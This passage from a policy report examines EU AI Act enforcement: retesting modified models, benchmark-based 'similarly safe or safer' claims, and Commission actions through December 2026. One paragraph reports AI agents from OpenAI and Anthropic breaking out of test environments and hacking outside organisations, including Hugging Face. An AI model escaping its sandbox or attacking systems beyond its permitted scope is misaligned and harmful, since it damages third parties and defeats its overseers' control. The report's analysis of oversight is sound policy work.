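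The Commission should therefore retest a modified model when many people use it or anyone can download it, whatever the compute figure. A short general test and a few questions on each hazard would be enough at first, provided the original and modified models answer the same questions. If a modification brings a model into the tier, the company that modified it may have fairly light obligations, because Recital 109 limits them to the modification.

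### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

Benchmark comparisons also have a role inside the tier, where they can spare a provider an independent evaluation. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out three conditions for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with regard to a particular risk:

- The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
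- On light but state-of-the-art benchmarks, all the new model's scores are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- There are no known differences between the models that could materially increase the risk, and no other reason to think that it has increased.

A small benchmark makes the condition on scores easy to meet, since two models can get similar scores on 198 questions even if one is clearly more capable. The code addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. At scores around 50% on a benchmark of that size, the new model would have to score about 8 percentage points lower than the other before the provider could be 95% confident that it was no more capable. The code gives no figure for the margin, so the AI Office should ask providers how they calculated theirs.

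The code's rules for choosing a reference model are also lenient. A model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve even if it never went through the full risk assessment, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If the model later loses its status as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

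### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Enforcement has been consistent with the internal note from early 2026 that put the criteria for systemic risk aside. It began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the actions since then have concerned what providers do rather than which models belong in the tier.

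The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore already treat some models as having systemic risk, presumably because of their training compute. Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models.

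In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models had breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing.

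*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), relying on Bloomberg's reporting, says formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The investigations would examine whether the companies managed their risks properly, and neither company's place in the tier appears to be in dispute. Still, breaking into a real company's systems is more convincing evidence of a cyber capability than any benchmark score, and the Commission could use such evidence in a future designation.

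The AI Office is also looking for better ways to test models that are already in the tier. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", which give independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The workshop will discuss who should qualify, how long they should stay, what they may publish and when a provider may delay or redact it. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

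As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model because of its capabilities. Article 52 requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission's page on the article links only to its guidelines. A list or designation may still exist, but neither the Commission's announcements on enforcement and evaluation nor the press reports on its inquiries mention one, and the first designation based on capabilities would be major news for every provider below the compute threshold.
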